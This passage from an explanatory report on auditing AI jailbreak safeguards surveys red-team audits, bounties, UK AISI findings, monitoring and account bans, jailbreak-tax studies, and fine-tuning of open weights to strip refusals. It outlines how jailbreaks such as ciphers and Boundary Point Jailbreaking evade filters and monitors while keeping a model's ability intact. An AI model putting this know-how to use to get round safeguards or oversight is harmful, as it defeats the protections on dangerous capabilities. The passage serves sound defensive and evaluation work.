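| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated search | 200,000 GPU hours in the part that OpenAI measured | New jailbreaks, which OpenAI then mitigated |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private teams | Not stated | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

A single A100 chip would take about 80 years to do 700,000 hours of work, and 1,000 of them would take a month. To find out whether the jailbreaks from this search were useful to an attacker, OpenAI tested them on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With all the safeguards on, the attacker solved 10.0%. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards until the attacker could solve none of the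 tasks with that jailbreak. This shows that the repair worked against one known attack, but it is little evidence about attacks that OpenAI hadn't found.

UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, including the rounds after OpenAI had responded to earlier findings. These jailbreaks held up through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI gives no success rates for them, so we can't tell how much better they were than the company's own jailbreaks. Attacks still remained despite a very large computing budget, and the institute expects that more testing would turn up similar ones.

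UK AISI's experts knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and had the same view of the filters and the monitor as the private teams. Their times are therefore closer to a lower limit on what a skilled outsider would need, and don't show that a criminal could break GPT-5.6 in an afternoon.

The smaller figure for Astra doesn't show that OpenAI searched less, because the 200,000 hours cover one part of the search and count only the computing used by the target, not by the models attacking it. OpenAI also says that newer attackers such as GPT-Red achieve more with the same computing. GPU hours are therefore a poor way to compare the effort behind two audits unless the developer counts the same things each time.

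Astra does seem harder to jailbreak. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The private teams' lack of findings also suggests this, though OpenAI counted only jailbreaks that unlocked forbidden behaviour and left the model capable. OpenAI's own search did find new ways to get help with developing exploits, but its attackers had an advantage over the private teams because they could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. If OpenAI had not already mitigated those jailbreaks when the private teams began, four experienced teams missed them.

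### A private bounty and a public demonstration

In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers privately and then invited the public to attack them, which companies rarely do with a defence. The classifiers are filters trained on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. In the private bounty, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000, and nobody succeeded.

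In February 2025 Anthropic put a demonstration online for a week. It had eight levels, each with a forbidden question. The 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000.

The private testers and the public attacked different systems, so the public's success doesn't show that the private testers missed something. The private testers faced a prototype that refused many harmless questions and was expensive to run. For the public demonstration, Anthropic used a later, practical version that increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points. A filter that blocks less is usually easier to get past. The questions and prizes also differed.

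Chance could also explain the difference. Suppose the two systems were equally hard to break and universal jailbreaks turned up at random, at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours. The probability of finding none in 3,000 hours would be

$$e^{-3000/3700} \approx 44\%.$$

The private result was not strong evidence that the defence would survive another few thousand hours of attacks. The public needed only about as many hours to break it as the private testers had already spent.

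### Fable 5 before and after its release

Anthropic tested Fable 5 much more heavily. SecurityWeek reports that an external bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreaks. SC Media describes a private bounty, probably the same one, in which none of 2,000 submissions contained a successful jailbreak. Even if each submission were an independent attempt, the success rate could still be as high as 0.15% by the rule of three, or about one in 670 submissions.

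Other testers did find jailbreaks, and the time they had seems to have mattered. 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware and failed. Trajectory Labs spent five days, wrote its own software to run the model, and got it to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. The two companies had different tasks, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Both also attacked the older Claude Opus 4.8 behind Fable's safeguards rather than Fable 5 itself. UK AISI had a shortened testing window. According to SC Media, it found a jailbreak for single messages within hours and had extended it after about two days. Anthropic concluded that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

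Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by 12 June the US government had learned of the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. Another researcher claimed a jailbreak soon after the launch. According to Kovacs, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A public release brings in weak and mistaken reports along with real ones, and the developer has to check them all quickly.

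Anthropic trained a new classifier in response to Amazon's finding. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change. The company restored access on 1 July, less than three weeks after the suspension. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

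### What a developer can do after release

The developer of a hosted model can repair it for everyone at once, as Anthropic did, whereas the worked example assumed that the developer would do nothing for 100 days. Suppose a forum publishes a jailbreak and people use it successfully 200 times a day. Blocking it after one day instead of five would reduce the number of successes from 1,000 to 200. Once the jailbreak is public, the speed of the repair matters more than another thousand attempts in the audit would have. Anthropic says it will begin mitigating the most severe jailbreaks immediately, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

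A repair may be narrow, though. The figure of more than 99% applies to the technique that Amazon reported, and a new technique may exploit the same weakness. Monitoring matters too, because a developer can't repair a weakness it doesn't know about. To research jailbreaks, Anthropic required customers using Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. When somebody reports a jailbreak, stored conversations can show who else has used it.

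On a deliberately difficult set of test cases, OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. Its misses are unlikely to be independent, because a method that hides one exchange from the monitor will probably hide the next. If it always does, an attacker has a 19.4% chance of getting five harmful cyber exchanges through unseen, compared with 0.03% if the misses were independent. The most dangerous jailbreaks may therefore be the ones that monitoring is least likely to detect.

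Account bans make attempts scarce. Say each attempt has a 1% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. An account then lasts about 100 attempts, and the 10 million attempts in the example would take about 100,000 accounts. If $p$ is the chance of a successful jailbreak on each attempt and $b$ is the chance of a ban, an account produces a success before it is closed with probability of roughly

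$$\frac{p}{p+b} = \frac{0.0003}{0.0003+0.01} \approx 2.9\%.$$

Per-account message limits have a similar effect because they force the attacker to wait or open more accounts. Neither measure makes a given jailbreak less likely to work. They also do little against someone who buys accounts from resellers, or who practises on an open model and sends the target only the finished attack.

Banning a suspicious account is a crude response when the user may be a security professional doing legitimate work. For Astra, OpenAI can instead leave the account open and apply stricter refusals. These block most tasks that could serve either attack or defence, including those an attacker would most want help with.

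Developers can also restrict the riskiest abilities to vetted customers, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has stricter safeguards, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. This greatly reduces the number of people who can attack the less protected version, but it makes approved accounts worth stealing. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit under the ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the setting for approved defenders. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes attackers who take over a trusted customer's account.

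Developers can continue testing a model after release. OpenAI says that it runs automated attacks on its models throughout deployment. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5. A bounty gives researchers a reason to tell the developer first. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a jailbreak the highest score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if it took months of specialist work to find or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. The same jailbreak can therefore be rated more severe once it becomes public.

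Continued testing also adds to the failed attempts on the developer's side, so $n$ in the worked example can grow after launch along with $M$. If attackers are numerous, $n$ won't grow as fast as $M$, but the developer can direct its tests at weak points and fix the problems it finds, whereas most attackers repeat one another's work.

All of these measures start when the public gets access or later. Delaying access gives auditors more time without giving outside attackers any. But a delay does nothing about models already on sale, and it postpones the new model's benefits along with its risks. Anthropic decided not to hold Fable 5 back for the weeks or months a more precise biology filter would have taken, and launched it with a very broad filter instead.

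### When the audited system changes

Repairs help the defender, but each one also makes the last audit a little less relevant, as do changes that developers make for their customers' convenience. After the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the rules of its broad biology filter to let more harmless requests through, so auditors who had attacked the original filter had no results for the revised one.

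Help Net Security reports that, in early testing, the move from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 cut the number of blocked requests by about 55%, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. That is possible if the filters have become better at recognising harmless requests, since most of the earlier blocks may have been mistakes. It is also possible that the new filters miss some jailbreaks that the wider filter used to block. Only new attacks on the new filters can settle this, and an audit of Fable 5.1 doesn't include any.

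Auditors can't repeat thousands of hours of testing after every update, but they can rerun the jailbreaks found in earlier audits. OpenAI did this with Astra and found no significant loss of protection against those jailbreaks. Because the attacks are static, rerunning them can detect old vulnerabilities that an update has reopened but is much less likely to detect new ones.

### Why released weights are different

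Almost none of these defences work once a developer publishes a model's weights. As with stolen weights, filters, monitoring and account bans don't apply to a copy on the attacker's own computer, and UK AISI notes that basic techniques cheaply remove the refusals trained into it. A company hosting an open model for customers can add filters and monitoring, but an attacker doesn't have to use that company.

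Repairs fail for a similar reason. If the library's chatbot runs only on the developer's server, the developer can block the recap trick the same evening it learns of it. Once thousands of people have downloaded the chatbot, the developer can publish a better version but can't make anyone delete the old one, so a jailbreak for the old weights works for as long as somebody keeps a copy.

Published weights don't change, so any researcher can repeat an audit without worrying that someone has quietly loosened a filter or swapped in a different version. But attackers' methods keep improving, so an old result gradually becomes too optimistic. The developer also has to do most of its defensive work before release. It can, for example, leave dangerous material out of the training data so that there is less for an attacker to recover. UK AISI describes early evidence that this can work without harming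 useful abilities, though it is unclear how precise or effective it will be in practice.

Open models also limit how long a hosted model's safeguards can help. Citing outside data, UK AISI put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months in late 2025. Once an open model catches up, an attacker blocked by a hosted model's safeguards can get the same ability from an open model with its safeguards removed. AISI calls the time before that happens an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use those months to find and fix software vulnerabilities with the hosted model before attackers have an unguarded model that can find them too.

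## Worst-case or realistic attackers: which to assume

Auditors cannot try everything that attackers may try after a model's release, so they have to decide which attackers to prepare for. They can assume the strongest attacker anyone can think of, with full access, the best known methods and plenty of compute, or they can assume likely attackers, with the access and money those attackers probably have. The choice can change the audit's result, because a model that withstands likely attackers can still fail against the strongest one.

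### The case for assuming the worst

Suppose an audit gives its attacker $100 of computing, and the library's chatbot keeps every ending secret. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, eight of them cost $384 for a day. If an attack using that much computing breaks the chatbot, the chatbot isn't secure, because almost anyone who wants the endings badly enough can pay. The $100 limit reflected the auditor's budget rather than the attackers'. It also gets less realistic every year, as computing gets cheaper and attacks get more efficient.

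Attackers' budgets are hard to predict, even for specialists. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report on the theft of AI models, gives the example of a break-in through the Chrome browser. An estimate of $500,000, the price of buying or developing a suitable exploit, might be far too high for a well-organised group that reuses the exploit, since attacking 50 targets brings the cost down to $10,000 each. Jailbreaks are even cheaper to reuse, since anyone can copy a published one.

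Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew about had never become public, so anyone who judges attackers by the known cases will underestimate them. Some attack tools are also cheaper than specialists realise. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

These examples come from ordinary hacking, but AI defences have a similar history. Defences for image classifiers kept failing when someone searched harder for attacks, and Nasr and colleagues broke most of the language-model defences they tested using attacks with a large budget. An auditor who assumes the worst case doesn't have to forecast who will attack or what methods they will have in two years, because a model that withstands the strongest attacker should also withstand weaker ones.

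### The case for realistic attackers

But models rarely pass a test against a very strong attacker, as UK AISI and Che and colleagues found. If an audit reports only whether the attacker succeeded, the system that UK AISI's expert broke in 10 minutes gets the same result as the one that took 7 hours. A developer who improved the first system until it matched the second would get no credit, and a customer couldn't tell which to buy.

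Wang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) that researchers should choose threat models that resemble real attacks. They point out that after more than a decade of work, researchers still haven't solved the simple version of the problem, in which an attacker with full access to the model may change an image only slightly. Language models give attackers far more freedom, so it could take a very long time to build one that nobody can break.

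They want testers to begin with a particular product and what it must not do. A model that helps novelists may need to write violent scenes that a maths tutor for children should refuse. The tester then asks who would want to make the product misbehave, how many such people there are, what resources they have and whether they know which model they are talking to. The test should also cover the whole system around the product, including monitoring and the staff who can close accounts.

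Wang and colleagues would have researchers give priority to long conversations, though many look for a single message that makes a chatbot misbehave. Models trained to resist single messages remain vulnerable to long conversations, they argue, and developers can filter or patch single-message attacks more easily. They say a realistic attacker has a limited number of queries to a hosted chatbot, since the developer may ban the account or fix the weakness.

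Wang and colleagues object specifically to attacks that use unlimited queries and do nothing to hide the attacker's goal. Their objection is weaker for attackers who disguise each request or practise on an open model first.

### What outsiders can reach in practice

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) compares real AI systems with the ones in research papers, using a survey of 271 people who build or run AI systems in industry. The anonymous questionnaire asked what an outsider could access, such as the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs. The researchers compared the answers with the access that six well-known attacks require.

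About a third of the participants (32.8%) said outsiders could send queries and see the outputs. A quarter (25.1%) gave outsiders no access. Only 4.1% allowed both queries and access to the model, a combination an attacker needs for a white-box attack with altered inputs.

The mismatch was clearest in the number of queries. The table compares what participants allowed with what published attacks need. "Evasion" means altering an input so that a model misclassifies it, and "model stealing" means copying a model by studying its answers.

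| Queries open to outsiders | Participants | Black-box evasion papers that need this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

The other 19.1% didn't answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. Most evasion papers assume the attacker can make between 100 and 1,000 queries, a limit that few companies set.

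The same figures also partly support the worst-case view. Of the participants who allowed any queries, just over half (24.1 out of 44.4 percentage points) allowed at least 1,000. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would therefore be impossible against most of the surveyed systems but possible against most of those that outsiders can query. Grosse and colleagues also found that all six attacks were possible against some of the systems.

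The survey ran from April to July 2023, and the researchers excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The six attacks didn't include jailbreaks. A public chatbot accepts messages from anyone, so it is more like the surveyed systems with generous limits than the average one. The results give auditors a good reason to find out what access attackers really have, but the percentages don't apply to chatbots. They also don't cover employees, who may have much more access than outsiders.

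### Where the two views part

People disagree partly because they are asking different questions. A researcher who claims that a new defence stops prompt injection needs to know whether anyone can break it, because one successful attack refutes the claim, however many resources the attack required. Someone deciding whether to release a product already expects that somebody could break it, and needs to know who could do so and with what resources.

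Even people who agree on the question may choose different attackers because they have different harms in mind. Suppose 2,000 novices each use a jailbreak to do $100 of damage, for a total of $200,000, while one expert team has a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of damage. The team's expected damage is $10 million, 50 times the novices' total. An auditor who tested only typical attackers would miss nearly all of the expected damage. When even the worst outcome is minor, such as a model revealing the ending of a novel, typical attackers are the right ones to test.

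Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They write that one set of instructions for a biological weapon may be more serious than a hundred minor violations. They also say that getting every refusal right is critical only where a single answer could cause outsized harm. For other harms, a developer can let some bad answers through and catch the user later.

This works only if the developer notices. An attack that takes 10,000 strange messages is easy to spot on a hosted service with good monitoring, but the developer can't see it if the attacker runs the model on their own computer. Wang and colleagues therefore want testers to attack the monitoring too, by trying to finish a harmful task without setting off an alarm. An auditor who assumes, but doesn't test, that attackers will be caught makes the audit easier without justification.

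It also matters whether the developer can undo a failure. Closing an account after the twentieth message prevents most of the damage from a fraud that takes hundreds of messages, but it achieves little if one answer has already given the attacker everything they need. The realistic view is strongest for harms that build up slowly and that the developer can see and stop. If a harm is sudden, severe and permanent, even supporters of this view have reason to plan for an unusually capable attacker.

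### How much a successful jailbreak is worth

A realistic attacker also has to want the result enough to pay for it. Let $V$ be what the attacker would gain from the model's full help and $C$ the cost of the jailbreak. If the jailbreak makes the answers worse, so that a fraction $t$ of the value is lost, the attack is worthwhile when

$$(1-t)V > C.$$

If a jailbreak costs $100 and reduces the value of the model's help by 8%, the full help must be worth at least $109 to the attacker for the attack to be worthwhile, compared with $1,250 if the reduction is 92%. If jailbreaks usually ruined a model's answers, developers could worry much less about them.

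In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this loss. It's hard to measure directly because few people can judge whether bomb instructions are correct, and testers rarely have an unrestricted model for comparison. So they took harmless questions with known answers and made models refuse them. In some tests they instructed or trained the model to refuse all mathematics or biology. In others they reworded school maths problems to be about bombs or drug dealing, so that the model's own safety training made it refuse. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers.

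They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that is lost, counting only the questions that the jailbroken model answered:

$$t = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy}}.$$

The experiments covered eight kinds of jailbreak, mainly on three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 1,000 biology questions and 1,000 school maths problems. The 70-billion-parameter Llama normally solved 93.9% of the maths problems. PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt, reduced that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. The largest reduction in any maths test was 92%. On the reworded problems, PAIR and TAP got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, and its accuracy fell by up to 26%.

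Other jailbreaks largely preserved the model's accuracy. These included fine-tuning it to stop refusing and filling the prompt with many examples of a model answering forbidden questions, though the second method worked less than 20% of the time on the biology questions. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy. The largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, generally lost as much accuracy as the smaller ones.

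A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) got a different result with newer models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked Anthropic's real safeguards. The models answered questions from five multiple-choice tests of biology and other science, on topics such as laboratory protocols and virology. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, because a real attacker would also look for the wording that works best.

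When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points), and Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost 7.7% (7.1 points). The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak, so an attacker can get better help from a jailbroken model than honest users got from last year's model.

The two studies disagree about whether stronger models lose less performance when jailbroken, but they could both be right, because they tested different attacks and models. In 19 of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested, the attacker wrote the question in a cipher. Haiku 4.5 often failed because it couldn't decode the question, while Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku couldn't. The most damaging attacks in the earlier study had another model rewrite the prompt, and decoding skill may not help much against those.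 The earlier study also compared different sizes of one 2024 model, while Zhu and colleagues compared successive models from one company.

The average also doesn't show how much accuracy a skilled attacker would lose, because an attacker can choose which jailbreak to use. Most of the 28 jailbreaks hardly ever got past Anthropic's current filters, so their effect on accuracy matters little in practice. Some complicated ciphers did get past, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that searches for text to confuse the filter, evaded it on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology questions, depending on the model, and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. On Opus 4.6 at its highest effort, the reduction was 2%. Making the attack better at evading the filter didn't make the answers any worse.

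An auditor should therefore assume that a capable attacker can jailbreak a model with almost no loss in its ability to answer questions. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on degraded answers when arguing that a model is safe. Their results support that advice, even though they tested only one company's models on harmless questions. In OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 on cybersecurity tasks, the best jailbreak likewise barely lowered the model's score.

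Losses may be larger on longer tasks. Zhu and colleagues found larger losses on questions that need more reasoning, and an average loss of 40% in a preliminary test where the model had to carry out a biology task as an agent. Small losses can also build up over many steps. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes ten steps without a mistake 60% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers its success rate per step to 88%, the model completes all ten without a mistake only 28% of the time. An attacker who can check the work along the way will do better, so the real loss depends on how easily the attacker can spot mistakes.

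### Open weights: assume fine-tuning

When a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers no longer need a jailbreak. Wang and colleagues, who otherwise argue for assuming weaker attackers, say that a realistic attacker with the weights can fine-tune the model, and that a few rounds of training are generally enough to break its safeguards. For open models, then, the realistic attacker and the strong one are much the same. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a rigorous assessment of an open model should cover a reasonable range of the changes a malicious party could feasibly make.

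Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* presents a worst-case study, but it assumes a specific attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. This attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Leaving out attackers who can makes sense, because they would gain little from the release.

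The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to answer specialist questions using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, with a browser and a command line.

One biology test asks long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20% on it. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version scored higher than the experts. An auditor who tested only the released version would have measured its refusals and learned nothing about its knowledge of the subject. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

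OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On four tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

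The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The model had never refused those tasks, and it mostly failed because it managed its time badly or gave up too early. It scored below o3, and without hints neither model could complete any of the harder exercises, which simulate an attack on a network.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought an attacker could make that many tries while privately searching public code for flaws, but that the risk of getting caught would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. The same ability is therefore more dangerous when attackers can work in private.

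OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned model didn't reach the High threshold in either field, and this finding contributed to the decision to release the original model. The study set a much better standard than counting refusals, but it has gaps. The training data were fairly small, the agent used simple tools, and nobody tried training the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original data. An attacker might improve on any of these. The study was also limited to the attack methods available in 2025.

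Comparing a new model with other open models can also hide a gradual rise in risk. OpenAI gave weight to the fact that, on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. That's relevant because an attacker who already has an equally good model gains little from a new one. But if each new open model scores 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous capabilities, the score rises by 30 points after ten releases, even though no single release looks like a big step. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say developers should consider the absolute risk as well as the increase.

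### Closed models: what if somebody steals the weights?

Attackers can steal a closed model's weights. RAND considers this serious because a thief avoids the enormous computing, data and expertise needed to train a leading model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. A thief needs only the model's basic design and enough computing to run it, and can then use it without restrictions or monitoring. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked, and nobody could undo the leak.

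RAND sorts possible thieves into five "operational capacity" (OC) categories by the size of the operation they could mount. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report about the theft of research know-how, uses the same categories.

| Category | People | Time | Budget up to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security training | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
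| OC2 | One capable security specialist | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 leading specialists | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

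An insider usually has far less money than the other attackers in RAND's OC3 category but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes a similar investment to defending against the others.

These categories show how much attackers differ between audits. FAR.AI estimated that a first universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost between $102 and $581, which is within OC1's budget. OpenAI's imagined attacker on gpt-oss spends at least OC3's full budget on computing alone. The comparison is loose, because RAND's categories describe skill in breaking into organisations, not skill in manipulating or training a language model. An attacker's budget also doesn't fully predict what they can steal. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even OC1 attackers could use some of the methods for stealing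 know-how, such as exploiting exposed passwords and careless former employees.

RAND also describes five security levels, each meant to protect the weights against the matching category. An auditor can use these levels to decide whether a closed model should be tested with fine-tuning. If the company could stop OC3 but not OC4, the auditor should assume that a determined state can get the weights, though an ordinary criminal group probably can't.

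Even a small chance that a model's weights will be stolen can add a lot of expected harm. If stolen weights would do 100 times as much harm as all the jailbreaks of the hosted service, a 1% chance of theft adds as much expected harm as the jailbreaks do. But for a model with no dangerous abilities, theft would mainly be a commercial loss, and fine-tuning tests would add little to the audit.

A hosted model with dangerous abilities needs tests against two kinds of attacker. One uses the public service with every safeguard on, has a realistic number of accounts and may have practised the attack elsewhere. The other has a stolen copy of the model and fine-tunes it. Weaknesses found in the two tests need different fixes, because better filters and faster bans help only against the first attacker.

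## How testing standards set the attacker and the effort

An auditor who knows which attackers to prepare for still has to decide how long to search. The auditor and the developer usually settle this between themselves. Standards bodies could instead estimate how much effort attackers will make after release and require the audit to match it.

### Turning attacker effort into audit hours

Imagine a standard for the library's chatbot. (All the numbers are invented.) Its drafters expect 50 teams to attack the chatbot for 40 hours each, or 2,000 hours in total. They double this to 4,000 as a safety margin, because their estimate may be too low. They also assume that auditors work five times as efficiently as outside attackers, since auditors can see why a filter blocked a message and nobody closes their accounts. The audit must therefore last 800 hours. For $n$ teams spending $h$ hours each,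 a safety margin $m$ and an efficiency factor $e$, the required time is

$$H = \frac{m\,n\,h}{e}.$$

If auditors have no efficiency advantage, $e$ is 1 and the audit must last 4,000 hours.

Nobody has measured $e$ well. Researchers could give five teams an auditor's access and five similar teams an ordinary account, then compare the average time each group needs to find a universal jailbreak. But if jailbreaks turn up at random at a steady rate and the first group is five times as fast, the 95% confidence interval for the true factor would still run from about 1.3 to 19. The required audit could then take from about 200 to 3,000 hours.

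Hours of testing also aren't interchangeable. Davies found that the same model can take hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only minutes for other harmful requests. An 800-hour requirement that doesn't say how to divide the time lets a developer spend most of it on whichever tests are easiest to arrange. An hour from someone who has broken dozens of systems is worth more than an hour from a new recruit.

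How the hours are grouped also matters. None of the 50 teams can develop an attack that takes 100 hours of continuous work. One audit team with 800 hours can, but it brings only one team's ideas. To address this, a standard could set hours for each domain and a minimum level of experience, and require both several independent teams and at least one long search.

The safety margin of 2 protects less than it seems to. Suppose the auditor finds nothing in 800 hours, which on these assumptions equals 4,000 hours of outside attack. By the rule of three, attackers could still find jailbreaks at a rate of up to 3 per 4,000 hours. In their 2,000 hours they would then find 1.5 on average, and the chance of at least one would be

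$$1-e^{-1.5} \approx 78\%.$$

(Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, not the efficiency factor.) Getting that upper limit below 10% would take a margin of about 29, or 11,600 audit hours. With a margin of 2, the auditor searches harder than the attackers are expected to, but that doesn't make the attackers likely to fail.

The figure of 50 teams is also a guess. If 2,000 people each spent an hour a day on attacks for 100 days, the total would be 200,000 hours, and the same formula would require 80,000 audit hours, or about 40 people working full time for a year. The attackers would spend much of their time repeating each other's work, so a standard could reasonably count fewer hours, but nobody knows how many fewer.

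The formula also needs a time period. If attackers spend 2,000 hours every three months, the developer must do another 800 hours of testing each quarter for as long as the model is on sale. Testing done after release could count towards these hours.

### Three standards compared

Existing standards rarely contain a calculation like this one, but they can be compared by the attacker they assume, the attacker's access and effort, who does the testing, what gets published and when to test again. GovAI, a research centre, published its recommendations on safeguards against biological misuse in June 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark that MLCommons, an industry consortium, released in October. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies that follow the European Union's Code of Practice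 for general-purpose AI. The last column of the table gives the template's rules for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Question | GovAI | Maple and colleagues | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which attacker? | Several kinds, matched to levels of safeguards | Someone who sends one message and reads the reply | Non-experts who want a weapon |
| What access? | Whatever each major version of the service offers | Text prompts only | The released service, with advanced abilities limited to verified customers |
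| What effort? | Developers report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards | Twelve known attacks | Thousands of hours |
| Who tests? | Developers report, and evaluators examine the wider safeguards | MLCommons | Qualified company teams and independent assessors |
| What do they publish? | Results on shared tests, including harmless requests blocked | Overall grades and results, without the attacks | Summaries of the framework and model reports, as necessary |
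| When do they retest? | When new findings emerge | With new versions of the benchmark | At set points in development and deployment |

Only METR's template puts anything like a number of hours on the search.

### GovAI's recommendations

Most of GovAI's seven recommendations concern what developers should report. Developers would test their safeguards on shared benchmarks, break down the results by type of biological risk, and say how well the model performs once someone has bypassed the safeguards. They would also report how often the safeguards block harmless requests.

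*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biological-risk nonprofit SecureBio, describes a shared benchmark. It tests whether models refuse dangerous biology questions while answering the safe ones that make up most scientific use.

GovAI also wants safeguards to become stronger within a tier of capability. Developers often sort models into a few broad tiers, and a model near the top of a tier may give an attacker much more help than one near the bottom. If both need the same safeguards, the developer has no reason to strengthen them until a model crosses into the next tier. A standard could avoid this by using the formula above and raising the safety margin gradually as the model becomes more capable.

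The remaining recommendations protect legitimate science. Vetted researchers would get access with fewer restrictions, and the developer would make up for this with closer oversight.

GovAI says current evaluations mostly cover safeguards in the model and leave out account controls and monitoring after release. It therefore sketches composite "safeguard levels" that would combine results on all of these and indicate which threat actors a deployment can withstand. The idea is promising because standards would have to specify the attacker, but combining the results will be hard.

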